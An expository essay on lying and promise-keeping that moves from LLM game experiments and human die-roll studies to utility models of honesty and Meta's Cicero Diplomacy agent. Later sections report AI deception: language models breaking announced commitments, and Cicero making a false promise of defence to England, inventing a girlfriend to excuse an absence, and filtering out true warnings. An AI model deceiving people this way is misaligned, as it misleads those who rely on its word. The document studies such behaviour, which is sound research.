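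In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do what they say they will do. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash (all since superseded), played six games in groups of three to five. In one game, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive dish. In another, they fish from a lake whose stock collapses if they catch too much.

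Each model read the rules, its own announcement and the other players' announcements, then chose an action privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Shi and colleagues call every departure a lie, but they also sort departures by whom they help or hurt if the other players do as they announced. The last column shows how often models made each kind of departure when the game offered an opportunity for it:

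| Kind of departure | Model's own payoff | Group's welfare | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | does not rise | 19.3% |

A win-win departure can be hard to object to. In the volunteer game, everybody loses $5 if nobody volunteers. If at least one player does, volunteers get nothing and everybody else gets $1. Suppose all three players have announced that they won't volunteer. A model that volunteers anyway saves itself $5 and leaves each of the others $6 better off, yet this counts as a broken promise. The selfish rate is a better measure of harmful promise-breaking, and it is about half the win-win rate.

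The main weakness is that the models never made the promises. The researchers assigned every possible announcement in turn, telling the model "You publicly announced" that action, so that each model would face the same opportunities. They suggest that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. The experiments with people give reason to doubt this. Vanberg's choosers treated other people's promises very differently from their own, and Charness and Dufwenberg's ready-made promises had little effect even though workers chose whether to send them.

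Assigning every possible announcement also makes a high rate of departing from announcements almost inevitable. A player who cares only about the payoff ignores its own announcement, because the announcement doesn't affect what any action earns. It matches the announcement only by chance, half of the time in the three games with two options and a sixth of the time in the three with six. If all six games count equally, it departs from its announcement 66.7% of the time, which was GPT-5-mini's rate at every group size. The nine models' average of 56.6% is lower, so the announcements seem to have had some influence. This might be a reluctance to break a promise, or just a tendency to repeat an action that the prompt mentions.

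The prompts also gave the models the goal of maximising their own payout and included no instruction to treat announcements as binding. A model that departed from its announcement to earn more was therefore following instructions. The results show that an announcement alone doesn't stop these models from pursuing a goal they have been given, but provide little evidence about whether a model would keep a promise it had chosen to make. A version of Vanberg's experiment could test this by having each model write its own promise and then play with either the player who had received it or a stranger who had received an equivalent one.

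Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to assess the models' explanations for 20,428 departures. For most models, the majority showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. This is consistent with a player that attends only to payoffs. But the prompt asked for "brief reasoning", so a model could have detected the conflict without mentioning it.

### Talk in repeated games and in a simulated firm

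Messages can change how models act even when nothing enforces them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of four games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In half of the matches, the models exchanged one-sentence messages before every round. With messages, they changed their action from one round to the next 18.9% of the time, down from 63.8% without them, and both players chose the cooperative action more often.

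Much of the fall comes from two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, they switched actions in more than 90% of rounds, often alternating together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Messages mostly ended this alternation. Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 switched only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points less often with messages. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play significantly less stable.

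This is consistent with the high rate of broken announcements, because Lorè and colleagues measured whether a model repeated its last action, not whether it did what its message said. A model that promised to cooperate but defected in every round would count as perfectly stable. The models also wrote their own messages and met the same partner again, so each had a record of how the other had behaved.

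Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, compared words with actions directly, though the words were reviews rather than promises. They simulated a trading firm in which Llama 3.3 70B played every role. A manager reviewed two traders and divided a fixed 2.0 units of capital between them. When the firm's founder attached consequences to the traders' performance, the average gap between their shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Yet the manager explicitly threatened to take away capital in only 0.3% of its messages.

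Anyone who monitored the firm by searching for threats would therefore have missed the change. But the manager's words carried some information about its actions. In a fifth of reviews, the tone was clearly positive or negative and the trader's capital changed. The tone matched the direction of the change in 68% of these reviews. In most of the others, the manager praised a trader whose capital it was cutting. Zhang and colleagues identified threats, praise and criticism with lists of phrases they hadn't checked against human judgement, so a more careful reader might have learned more from the reviews.

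## Reporting a private die roll: the norm of honesty as a utility function

Many people avoid lying even when the lie would disappoint nobody and could never come to light. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first number they rolled. Students earned the number they reported in Swiss francs (then worth about $0.80 each), except that a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing did not reveal the first roll.

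Nobody can tell whether a particular student lied, but honest reports of a fair die would be spread evenly over the six payments. The table shows what 389 first-time participants claimed and what two other groups, who were paid for accurate guesses, expected people to claim. The first of these guessing groups was new to the experiment, and the second had taken part before.

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
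|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everybody were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Actual claims | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Newcomers' average guess | 9.3% | 13.9% | 14.8% | 17.0% | 16.8% | 28.2% |
| Experienced participants' average guess | 3.8% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 22.6% | 47.6% |

A student gains nothing by falsely claiming 0, so the 6.4% who claimed 0 were presumably honest people who had rolled a 6. Honest people roll every number equally often, which suggests that about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, would report any roll truthfully. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would claim 5 francs whatever they rolled. Roughly another 20% seem to be partial liars, who claim more than they rolled but less than the maximum.

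The average claim was 3.52 francs, compared with 2.50 if everybody had been honest and 5 if everybody had lied as much as possible. The students took about 41% of the extra money they could have gained by lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

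### What a lie costs the person who tells it

Abeler and colleagues wrote down many possible explanations for this restraint, worked out where their predictions differ, and ran new experiments to choose between them. Two motives besides money came out ahead: people want to be honest, and they want others to see them as honest. A simple utility function over behaviour with both motives is:

U(report) = payment − c (if the report is false) − s × P(false | report)

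Here c is the utility the speaker loses by lying, and s measures how much the speaker minds being suspected of lying. The last term depends on how likely an observer would think it is, given the report, that the speaker lied.

Take a student who rolls a 1 and shares the newcomers' expectations. They expected 28.2% of people to claim 5 francs. Only 16.7% of people roll a 5, so about 41% of those claims would be false. They expected 16.8% to claim 4, almost exactly the honest share, so only about 1% of those claims would look false. The table gives the utility of three possible reports, with the best one in bold:

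| The student's motives | Claim 1 (true) | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | 1 | 4 | **5** |
| Small cost of lying (c = 1) | 1 | 3 | **4** |
| Small cost of lying and dislike of suspicion (c = 1, s = 4) | 1 | **3.0** | 2.4 |
| Large cost of lying (c = 5) | **1** | −1 | 0 |

Claiming 4 becomes better than claiming 5 once s exceeds about 2.5, because the extra franc no longer makes up for the extra suspicion.

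The students claimed 4 27% of the time, which is more often than a dislike of lying can explain if it depends only on how much the lie earns. Someone who dislikes all lies equally either tells the truth or claims the maximum. Someone who minds big lies more than small ones might add 2 francs to every roll, up to the maximum, and so claim 4 only after rolling a 2. A population of such people would claim 4 at most 16.7% of the time.

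Some of the excess may be modesty. When the researchers removed the die and let 34 students choose a payment, 29 took 5 francs and four took 4. It is unclear whose suspicion people worry about. In one version, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and put the rest in a box, so nobody could learn what each had claimed. The claims hardly changed. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi therefore suggest that people want to keep a good opinion of themselves. If so, the observer in the formula is partly the speaker.

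The formula has more trouble explaining the effect of experience. Among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. Experienced participants expected more lying, so a claim of 4 or 5 should have looked more suspicious to them. The gap in suspicion between the two claims stayed almost the same, which is consistent with partial lying continuing. But greater suspicion should have made both lies less attractive relative to the truth, and people instead lied more.

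### Lies with a victim

Only the experimenters lost money when a student exaggerated a die roll. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, studied lies that take money from another participant. The speaker knew what two options would pay each player and told the listener which one would earn the listener more. The listener, who knew none of the payments, then chose. For comparison, other participants picked an option themselves, without having to say anything. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, give the results:

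| Payments if the speaker is honest and believed (speaker, listener) | Payments if the speaker lies and is believed | Speakers who lied | People who picked the selfish option themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 91% |

Many people who would take the money would not lie to get it, which is good evidence for a cost of lying. Listeners followed the advice about 80% of the time, so Gneezy also carried out the other participants' own choices with 80% probability.

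A fixed cost of lying can't explain these results alone. The speaker gains $1 from lying in both of the first two rows, yet people lied less than half as often when the listener stood to lose $10 instead of $1. Adding λ, the speaker's weight on the listener, accounts for the difference. For a speaker with λ = 0.05 whose advice is always followed, the selfish option is worth 0.90 more than the honest one in the first row, 0.45 more in the second and 9 more in the third. If the fixed cost is 0.6, this speaker lies in the first and third rows but not in the second. If they could choose without lying, they would take the selfish option in all three.

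Battigalli and colleagues show that guilt about disappointing the listener would produce the same order. A listener who gets $5 instead of $15 is more disappointed than one who gets $5 instead of $6, so people lie less in the second row than in the first. People lie more in the third row than in the first because the speaker gains ten times as much, while the listener's disappointment is less than ten times as great, since some listeners never expected as much as $15.

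Unlike a fixed aversion to lying, guilt also doesn't apply to poker players, whose opponents expect them to mislead. But guilt doesn't fully replace aversion to lying as an explanation. Battigalli and colleagues accept that many people dislike lying even when a lie would earn everybody more, and that this dislike helps to explain the difference between the last two columns.

### Inflated reports that listeners can decode

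In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) worked out how the game between the director and the engineer, who wants b more than the share x that a repair needs, changes when lying itself lowers the engineer's payoff. When lying had no direct effect on payoffs (cheap talk), a bias of 1/4 was enough to make every report useless.

Now suppose that reporting r when the truth is x costs the engineer k(r − x)², so that small exaggerations are cheap and large ones expensive. The cost might be a bad conscience, the work of falsifying accounts or the risk of an audit. A slightly higher report makes the director believe that x is higher and release more money, but it also makes the lie bigger. The engineer exaggerates up to the point where these two effects balance. For k = 1, Kartik's solution is

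x = r − (1 − e^(−4r))/4

and the director can use this formula to recover x from the report.

| Repair needs | Engineer reports | Director releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| more than 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Almost every report is false, but for repairs below 0.66 none of them misleads the director. Above 0.66, the engineer can't exaggerate enough to distinguish one repair from another, because no report can be higher than 1, so the director learns only that the repair is large. If reports had no upper limit, the director could infer the size of the repair from any report.

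The engineer would do worse by being honest. If the repair needs 0.50 and the engineer says so, the director takes this for an exaggeration and releases only 0.28. The engineer's loss is then 0.217, compared with 0.119 after reporting 0.74. Both players still do better than they would without a penalty for lying. The director's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.003, and the engineer's from 0.146 to 0.108, including the penalty. The engineer's average loss would be only 0.063 if the director could count on honest reports.

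The result depends on the director understanding the game. A director who took reports at face value would release 0.74 for a repair that needs 0.50, which is almost the 0.75 the engineer wants.

At this bias, reports convey some information whenever the cost of lying is above zero. As k rises, reports approach the truth. As k falls towards zero, more engineers make the highest claim. Experimenters often find that people reveal more than cheap-talk theory allows, and Kartik notes that lying costs could explain this.

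### Sellers who compete

A seller who dislikes lying may still be tempted to lie when there is a rival. In *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022), a seller knows whether a product is good or bad, and the buyer knows only that it is more likely to be bad. If the buyer declines, each gets 5. If the buyer accepts, a good product earns each of them 10, and a bad one earns the seller 21 and the buyer nothing. If both care only about money, nobody trades, because the buyer learns nothing from the seller's claims and would earn less than 5 on average by buying.

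The researchers built costs for sellers' lying and guilt and for buyers' disappointment into the payoffs, rather than trying to measure participants' natural dislike of lying. A seller who is sure of being believed admits to having a bad product only if the assigned costs exceed 16, the difference between 21 and 5. With these costs, sellers' claims carried some information and buyers relied on them. When only money was at stake, most participants behaved as the no-trade equilibrium predicts.

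Adding a second seller made things worse for everybody. Sellers with bad products lied more, even those with high assigned costs, because an honest seller risked losing the buyer to the other. Buyers treated the claims much as they had before, so they bought more often and more often ended up with a bad product. But in the game where "6" came to mean 5, listeners discounted inflated promises. Agranov and colleagues point out that their seller game is about a hidden fact and the other game is about a future action, which may partly explain the difference.

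The researchers assigned the costs of lying, so the experiment shows what happens in a market where lying is costly, but it doesn't show that people incur such costs when no one assigns them.

### A norm that depends on other people

The costs so far apply whatever other people do. But the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. Someone who returns extra change in a town where everybody does might keep it in a town where nobody does.

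Her model subtracts a penalty from the payoff of a person who breaks a norm. The penalty is the largest loss that the violation causes anybody else, multiplied by the person's sensitivity to the norm, n. We can apply it to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose the norm is to cooperate with people who cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator costs that person 3, so the penalty is 3n. Nobody breaks the norm by defecting against a defector. These are the utilities for a player with n = 1:

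| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, without the norm | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, with the norm | 2 | 1 |

Without the norm, defecting is better whatever the other player does. The norm makes cooperating the best choice for a player who expects the other to cooperate, provided n is at least 2/3. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, so the norm doesn't guarantee cooperation.

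Which of the two happens depends on what the players expect. If a player thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 1/2. For a player with n = 2, the threshold is 1/5. A fixed penalty of 3 for every defection would instead make cooperating the best choice whatever the player expected.

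This threshold may help explain why bad examples affect people more than good ones. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao found that people follow a norm much less after seeing others break it, but not much more after seeing others keep it. Someone with n = 1 who puts the chance of cooperation, p, at 60% already cooperates, so good examples can't change what they do, but a few bad ones can push p below 50%.

Conditional honesty could also explain why the Zurich students lied more the second time. Those with experience expected nearly half of all participants to claim 5 francs, and people may feel less bound by a rule that they think others are breaking. The guesses don't prove this, though, because lying may itself lead people to expect others to lie.

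### Can such a utility explain anything?

Any behaviour maximises some utility function over behaviour. If a student always claims 3 francs, we can assign the student a utility of 1 for claiming 3 and 0 for claiming anything else. This function fits perfectly but explains nothing, because it only restates what the student did. A critic may suspect that utility functions with terms for costs of lying, dislike of suspicion and sensitivity to norms also restate behaviour, only more elaborately.

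The suspicion is fair if researchers add a new term whenever behaviour surprises them, but data can refute a utility function with a fixed form. If the dislike of lying depended only on the gain, no more than a sixth of people would claim 4 francs, but more of the Zurich students did. The formula with c and s can also be tested on a new case, in which students simply choose a payment. There is then no truth to misreport, so both terms disappear and everybody should take the maximum. 85% did, compared with 35% of those who rolled a die. The prediction is roughly right, but the remaining 15% indicate that the formula leaves something out.

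A better answer is to measure the extra term separately, before looking at the behaviour it should explain. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, asked people to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. People could earn this money only by reporting what they thought others would say, so the ratings measured a shared norm and not private opinions. The researchers then used the ratings to explain the choices of other participants, with a utility of the form

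U(action) = value of the money + γ × appropriateness of the action

where γ is how much the person cares about the norm.

They tested it on two ways of dividing $10 with a stranger. In one version, the chooser started with all the money and could give some away. In the other, each person started with $5, and the chooser could give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions, so a utility that depends only on who ends up with what predicts the same choices in both. But raters considered it worse to take the stranger's $5 than to give nothing, and choosers in the second version were correspondingly less selfish.

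*Communication and Social Preferences* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2021) tested a different motive, envy. In some rounds of its game, the speaker earned 20 whatever the listener did, while a well-informed listener could earn as much as 160. Speakers could not earn more by lying, but many lied anyway, even with practice over 40 rounds. A separate task measured participants' attitudes to unequal payments. Envious people who were not inclined to help others were more likely to lie in these rounds, but envious people who liked to help others were not. Envy is a real explanation here because it was measured in a task that involved no lying.

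Cabrales and colleagues have weaker evidence on honesty. Some speakers told the truth when lying would have paid, and their attitudes to unequal payments didn't explain it. The researchers suggest an aversion to lying as the main candidate explanation. They inferred this aversion mainly by ruling out the alternative, without measuring it directly, so it is more open to the critic's objection.

### Duties that no payment outweighs

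Even a well-measured cost of lying may misdescribe people who regard honesty as a duty. A cost of 5 implies that a person would lie for 6, but these people might refuse to lie for any amount.

The die task can't distinguish these people, because anyone with a cost of lying above 5 francs behaves exactly like someone with an absolute duty to be honest. Higher payments can help, because they should turn some honest people into liars if people have many different costs. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payments, 32% of students claimed the maximum, compared with 39% in the same sessions at the usual rate. With only about 80 students in each group, this is weak evidence that payment doesn't matter, but other studies have found the same. *Incentives and cheating* reports that higher incentives don't increase the share of lies in games of this kind, and replicates the result. But the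 cost of lying might grow with the payment, which would produce the same pattern.

Gneezy's results can be read in a similar way. The share of speakers who lied was 55%, 40% and 57% of the share who picked the selfish option when no lie was necessary. These ratios differ much less than the payments do. They roughly fit a model by Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. In that model, a larger payment would lead more people to prefer the selfish outcome, but the people who never lie still wouldn't lie to get it.

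We could represent a duty not to lie as an infinite penalty for lying, but then a plan with a one in a million chance of ending in a lie would be exactly as bad as a certain lie, since both would have an expected utility of minus infinity. Ranking options by honesty first and using money only to break ties distinguishes the two plans, but money still never justifies even the tiniest increase in the chance of lying. A very large but finite penalty avoids both problems, but it means accepting that the duty has limits.

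A duty not to lie also differs from a wish for fewer lies in the world. Someone with that wish would tell one lie to prevent five by other people, while someone with the duty might refuse. A utility function over behaviour can express the refusal if it penalises only the agent's own lies. If the agent would also refuse to lie today to avoid telling five lies tomorrow, the function must penalise only the lie the agent is about to tell. The function then describes the duty accurately but doesn't explain it, because we chose the penalty to fit the duty.

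### Artificial agents that learn norms

Researchers can also give artificial agents a reward for following norms. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated 100 agents in an epidemic. The agents moved between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic, and learned by trial and error which actions brought rewards. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal such as shopping and lost 1 for failing. It gained 0.5 for following the norm that infected agents stay out of public places, and lost 0.5 for breaking it.

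These rewards alone wouldn't have kept an infected agent at home, because it got 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for going shopping and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for staying in. Other agents could deter it by forcing offenders into quarantine, which reduced their reward by 1, warning them that they risked punishment, or hinting at disapproval by being cold. The learning agents treated a warning as half of a punishment and a hint as 30% of one. The researchers kept the total amount of information roughly equal and found that groups which used warnings or hints as well as punishment settled into the norm faster, had to punish less and reached more of their goals.

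The simulation started with the norm already in place, so the agents learned to comply with it, not to invent it. All the warnings and hints were honest, and every agent could interpret them. An agent that wanted the café to itself might warn others away with false threats, and the simulation can't show whether the norm would survive that.

Agents can also learn norms by watching others. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (2024), Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan designed agents that assume most others follow a common set of rules while pursuing their own goals. If several agents walk past fruit that they could easily have picked, a newcomer can infer by Bayes' rule that picking it is probably forbidden. Groups of such agents converged on shared rules even when they began with different beliefs about them. Agents that believed in a rule followed it, which gave newcomers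 evidence for the rule and helped make the assumption of common rules true.

More recent work has replaced these purpose-built agents with language models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired language models and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each population came to share one name, although each model had access only to its own past encounters. A committed minority could then switch the population to another name. But these models had no reason to depart from the shared name once others used it, whereas a liar gains precisely when everyone else is honest. The result is evidence that language models can form conventions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep a norm that lowers their own reward.

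### How talk can change a norm

People learn norms by watching others and by hearing them talk about what is acceptable. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan argues that a remark can change what is permissible in the rest of a conversation, even if nobody notices. For example, suppose someone mentions at lunch that they always round up their expenses, and the others laugh. For the rest of that lunch, it is acceptable to admit to the same thing, and a colleague who objects will seem to be the one breaking the rules.

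The rules of the lunch conversation stop applying when lunch ends, but the listeners keep their new beliefs about what their colleagues do and approve of. If honesty is conditional in Bicchieri's sense, those beliefs can change what they do next. Suppose an employee faces the same payoffs as the player with n = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and is honest as long as they think more than half of their colleagues are. They first estimate that 60% are honest. If the remark "everybody here rounds up" lowers their estimate to 40%, they start rounding up too. If enough others hear the remark and reason the same way, it will become true, even if it was false at first.

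A vigilant listener would lower the estimate by less, because people who round up their expenses look better if everybody does it. The same remark from an auditor, who gains nothing by excusing anyone, could weaken the norm more.

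## Negotiating with people in Diplomacy: the Cicero system

Diplomacy is a board game about the great powers of Europe just before the First World War. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres, and a player who controls a majority of them wins. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everybody then submits orders at the same time, one for each army or fleet. A unit can support the move of another unit, even another player's, so players need allies to make progress. But nothing enforces an agreement, and players learn that an ally has broken a promise only when they see the orders. Allies have mixed motives, because they gain from working together for a while but only one of them can win.

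### From a plan to a message

In 2022, researchers at Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes a fairly small language model joined to a separate planning program. The researchers trained the language model on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from games that people had played online.

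Cicero starts by predicting what the other players will do. A model that imitates human players estimates this from the board and the conversation, and the planner then adjusts the estimate towards moves that would benefit the player making them. If a player promises to retreat, the predicted chance of a retreat rises, but it rises less if the player would gain by breaking the promise. This is a form of vigilance, though Cicero doesn't classify messages as true or false.

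In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for a French withdrawal, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, and moves its own fleet back. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees but asks France to leave two territories undefended, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

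Cicero then chooses its own best orders given these predictions. To write to another player, it combines them with whichever likely set of orders for the recipient would help Cicero most. Bakhtin and colleagues call this combination an intent, and the language model writes a message to fit it. For example, if the intent includes Italy supporting Cicero's move into Bulgaria, the message might ask Italy for that support. Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its own orders from the latest version at the end of the turn.

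The language model needed messages labelled with matching orders to learn how messages relate to intents. The orders that people actually gave were unsuitable labels because they sometimes lie or change their minds. The researchers instead inferred the orders each message implied, using a model trained on conversations that seemed truthful. In a test on 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but no intent.

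Finally, Cicero filters its messages. Some filters look for nonsense, and one removes messages that contradict the intent. Another removes messages that would lower Cicero's expected reward, such as one that tells an opponent where Cicero is about to attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also won a tournament with 21 participants. The researchers didn't tell opponents that they were playing an AI. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts after a game, but nobody identified Cicero as an AI.

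### A reward for playing like people

Programs can master chess by playing against copies of themselves, but this doesn't work well in Diplomacy. An earlier program that learned this way was better than people at a two-player version but did poorly in games with several human players, because it hadn't learned what potential allies would expect.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed the method that Cicero's planner uses. It assumes that each player maximises

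expected reward − h × distance from human play

The papers call the weight λ, but h avoids confusion with the speaker's weight on the listener. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the planner's probability for each action with the probability that a human player would choose it:

distance = Σ P(action) × ln [P(action) / human P(action)]

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy makes the probability of each action proportional to

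human P(action) × e^(reward/h)

This is the softmax rule with a precision of 1/h, except that it starts from human habits instead of treating all actions equally.

Suppose that in some position people keep faith with an ally 90% of the time and betray the ally 10% of the time. Keeping faith is worth 1 and betrayal is worth 2. With h = 1, the two actions get weights of 0.9 × e¹, or 2.45, and 0.1 × e², or 0.74. The planner therefore keeps faith 77% of the time. With h = 0.2, the weights are about 134 and 2,203, and it keeps faith only 6% of the time. The table also shows what happens if people are less loyal:

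| Penalty weight h | People keep faith 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 45% | 8% |
| 1 | 77% | 27% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Penalizing a program for unusual play doesn't necessarily make it weaker. In chess, Jacob and colleagues combined a model that imitated strong amateurs with a search for good moves. With suitable settings, the combination predicted the amateurs' moves slightly better than the imitation model alone (54.3% against 53.2%) and also beat that model. In Diplomacy without talk, their method predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

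Cicero mainly used this method to predict other players. To choose its own final orders, it added h × ln(human probability) to the expected reward of each option, with h = 0.003, and took the option with the highest total. At that weight, it would break an agreement to gain 0.007 in expected reward, even if a human would be nine times as likely to keep the agreement as to break it. If the reward is an expected share of the game's points, 0.007 is less than one percentage point.

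An agent that plans with a human-like anchor can still make many surprising moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game played by Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early, which players often treat as an act of war, and ended in an extremely strong position.

*Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) applies the same penalty to language. Its speaker and listener are rewarded for understanding each other and penalized for departing from the usual meanings of words, just as Cicero's planner is penalized for departing from human moves. The model reproduces the inference from "some" to "not all", and its calculation closely resembles the Rational Speech Acts framework.

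### Why the penalty is not a moral norm

The planner's objective is a utility function over behaviour, because it depends on how the planner acts as well as on the reward. But it values actions for being common among people, whether or not they are right. This table compares four policies in the example with h = 1:

| Policy | Expected reward | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always betray | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |
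| Always keep faith | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Keep faith 90% of the time, as people do | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Keep faith 77% of the time | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.16 |

The planner's formula penalises perfect loyalty, because people are not perfectly loyal. By contrast, a worker in the trust game who dislikes breaking promises loses utility only by breaking one. Bicchieri's norm followers are more like the planner, since their behaviour depends on what they expect others to do. But they also consider what others think they should do, which the planner's formula does not include.

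A promise can still influence the planner, because the model of human play takes the conversation into account. Suppose people leave a neighbour alone 50% of the time when they have promised nothing and 90% of the time after promising peace. If attacking is worth 2 and peace is worth 1, a planner with h = 1 keeps the peace 27% of the time without a promise and 77% of the time with one, even though its utility has no term for promises. This effect almost disappears when h is very small, as in Cicero's choice of its own orders.

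### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their main evidence is that they designed Cicero to base its messages to other players on the orders it intends to give that turn. Mike Lewis, one of the designers, went further, saying Cicero would never intentionally backstab its allies.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this with examples from the game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the promise after planning the attack. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When asked why,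 it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

Cicero also made up details about a personal life. After a technical fault kept it out of a game for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples show that Cicero deceived people, but they don't show how often, since Park and colleagues selected them. Cicero could also have produced these messages without a hidden plan to deceive. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and didn't model how dialogue would affect relationships later in the game. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on such a plan, because it covers any systematic creation of false beliefs that serves an aim other than the truth, whatever the system itself believes.

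Cicero's design could let such messages through in several ways. Only the current turn's orders in an intent came from Cicero's plan. Orders for later turns came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year had no connection with what Cicero would do. The intent also didn't cover claims unrelated to orders, such as a mention of a girlfriend. The filter for messages that contradict the intent caught only 65% of them in a test. If that rate and the experts' judgements applied in real games, roughly 3% of the messages Cicero sent would have contradicted its plan.

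The filter that protects Cicero's expected reward could remove a true warning of an attack but let through a friendly remark to the same player. Cicero's messages could therefore match its intentions and still leave that player with a false belief. A contestant in the stick contest misleads in a similar way by choosing which true evidence to show.

### An honest promise that Cicero breaks

Cicero can change its plan after accurately reporting it to another player. Suppose Cicero is playing France and tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel this turn. Staying out is worth 2 and attacking is worth 1, so the message matches Cicero's plan when it is sent. Germany then offers to support an attack, which raises the value of attacking to 3, so Cicero recalculates and attacks.

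Cicero could warn England about the new plan, but the filter would probably remove the message because it would help England defend itself. The original promise affects the final choice only through the model of human play. If people keep such a promise 90% of the time, h would have to be above 0.46 to prevent the attack. A fixed penalty of more than 1 for breaking a promise would also prevent it, regardless of how people usually behave.

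Lewis's claim about backstabbing may therefore be compatible with many of the betrayals players experienced. A player who relies on a promise needs it to hold when the orders are revealed, so it helps little that the promise was sincere several messages earlier.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games, each with two to four human players and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. This time, the human players knew they were playing against an AI. They wrote down their planned moves before each negotiation, and marked which messages they sent were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies.

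The researchers used a program to extract promised and suggested moves from the messages. They counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the final orders. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages that the recipient thought were lies |
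|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% | – |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% | – |

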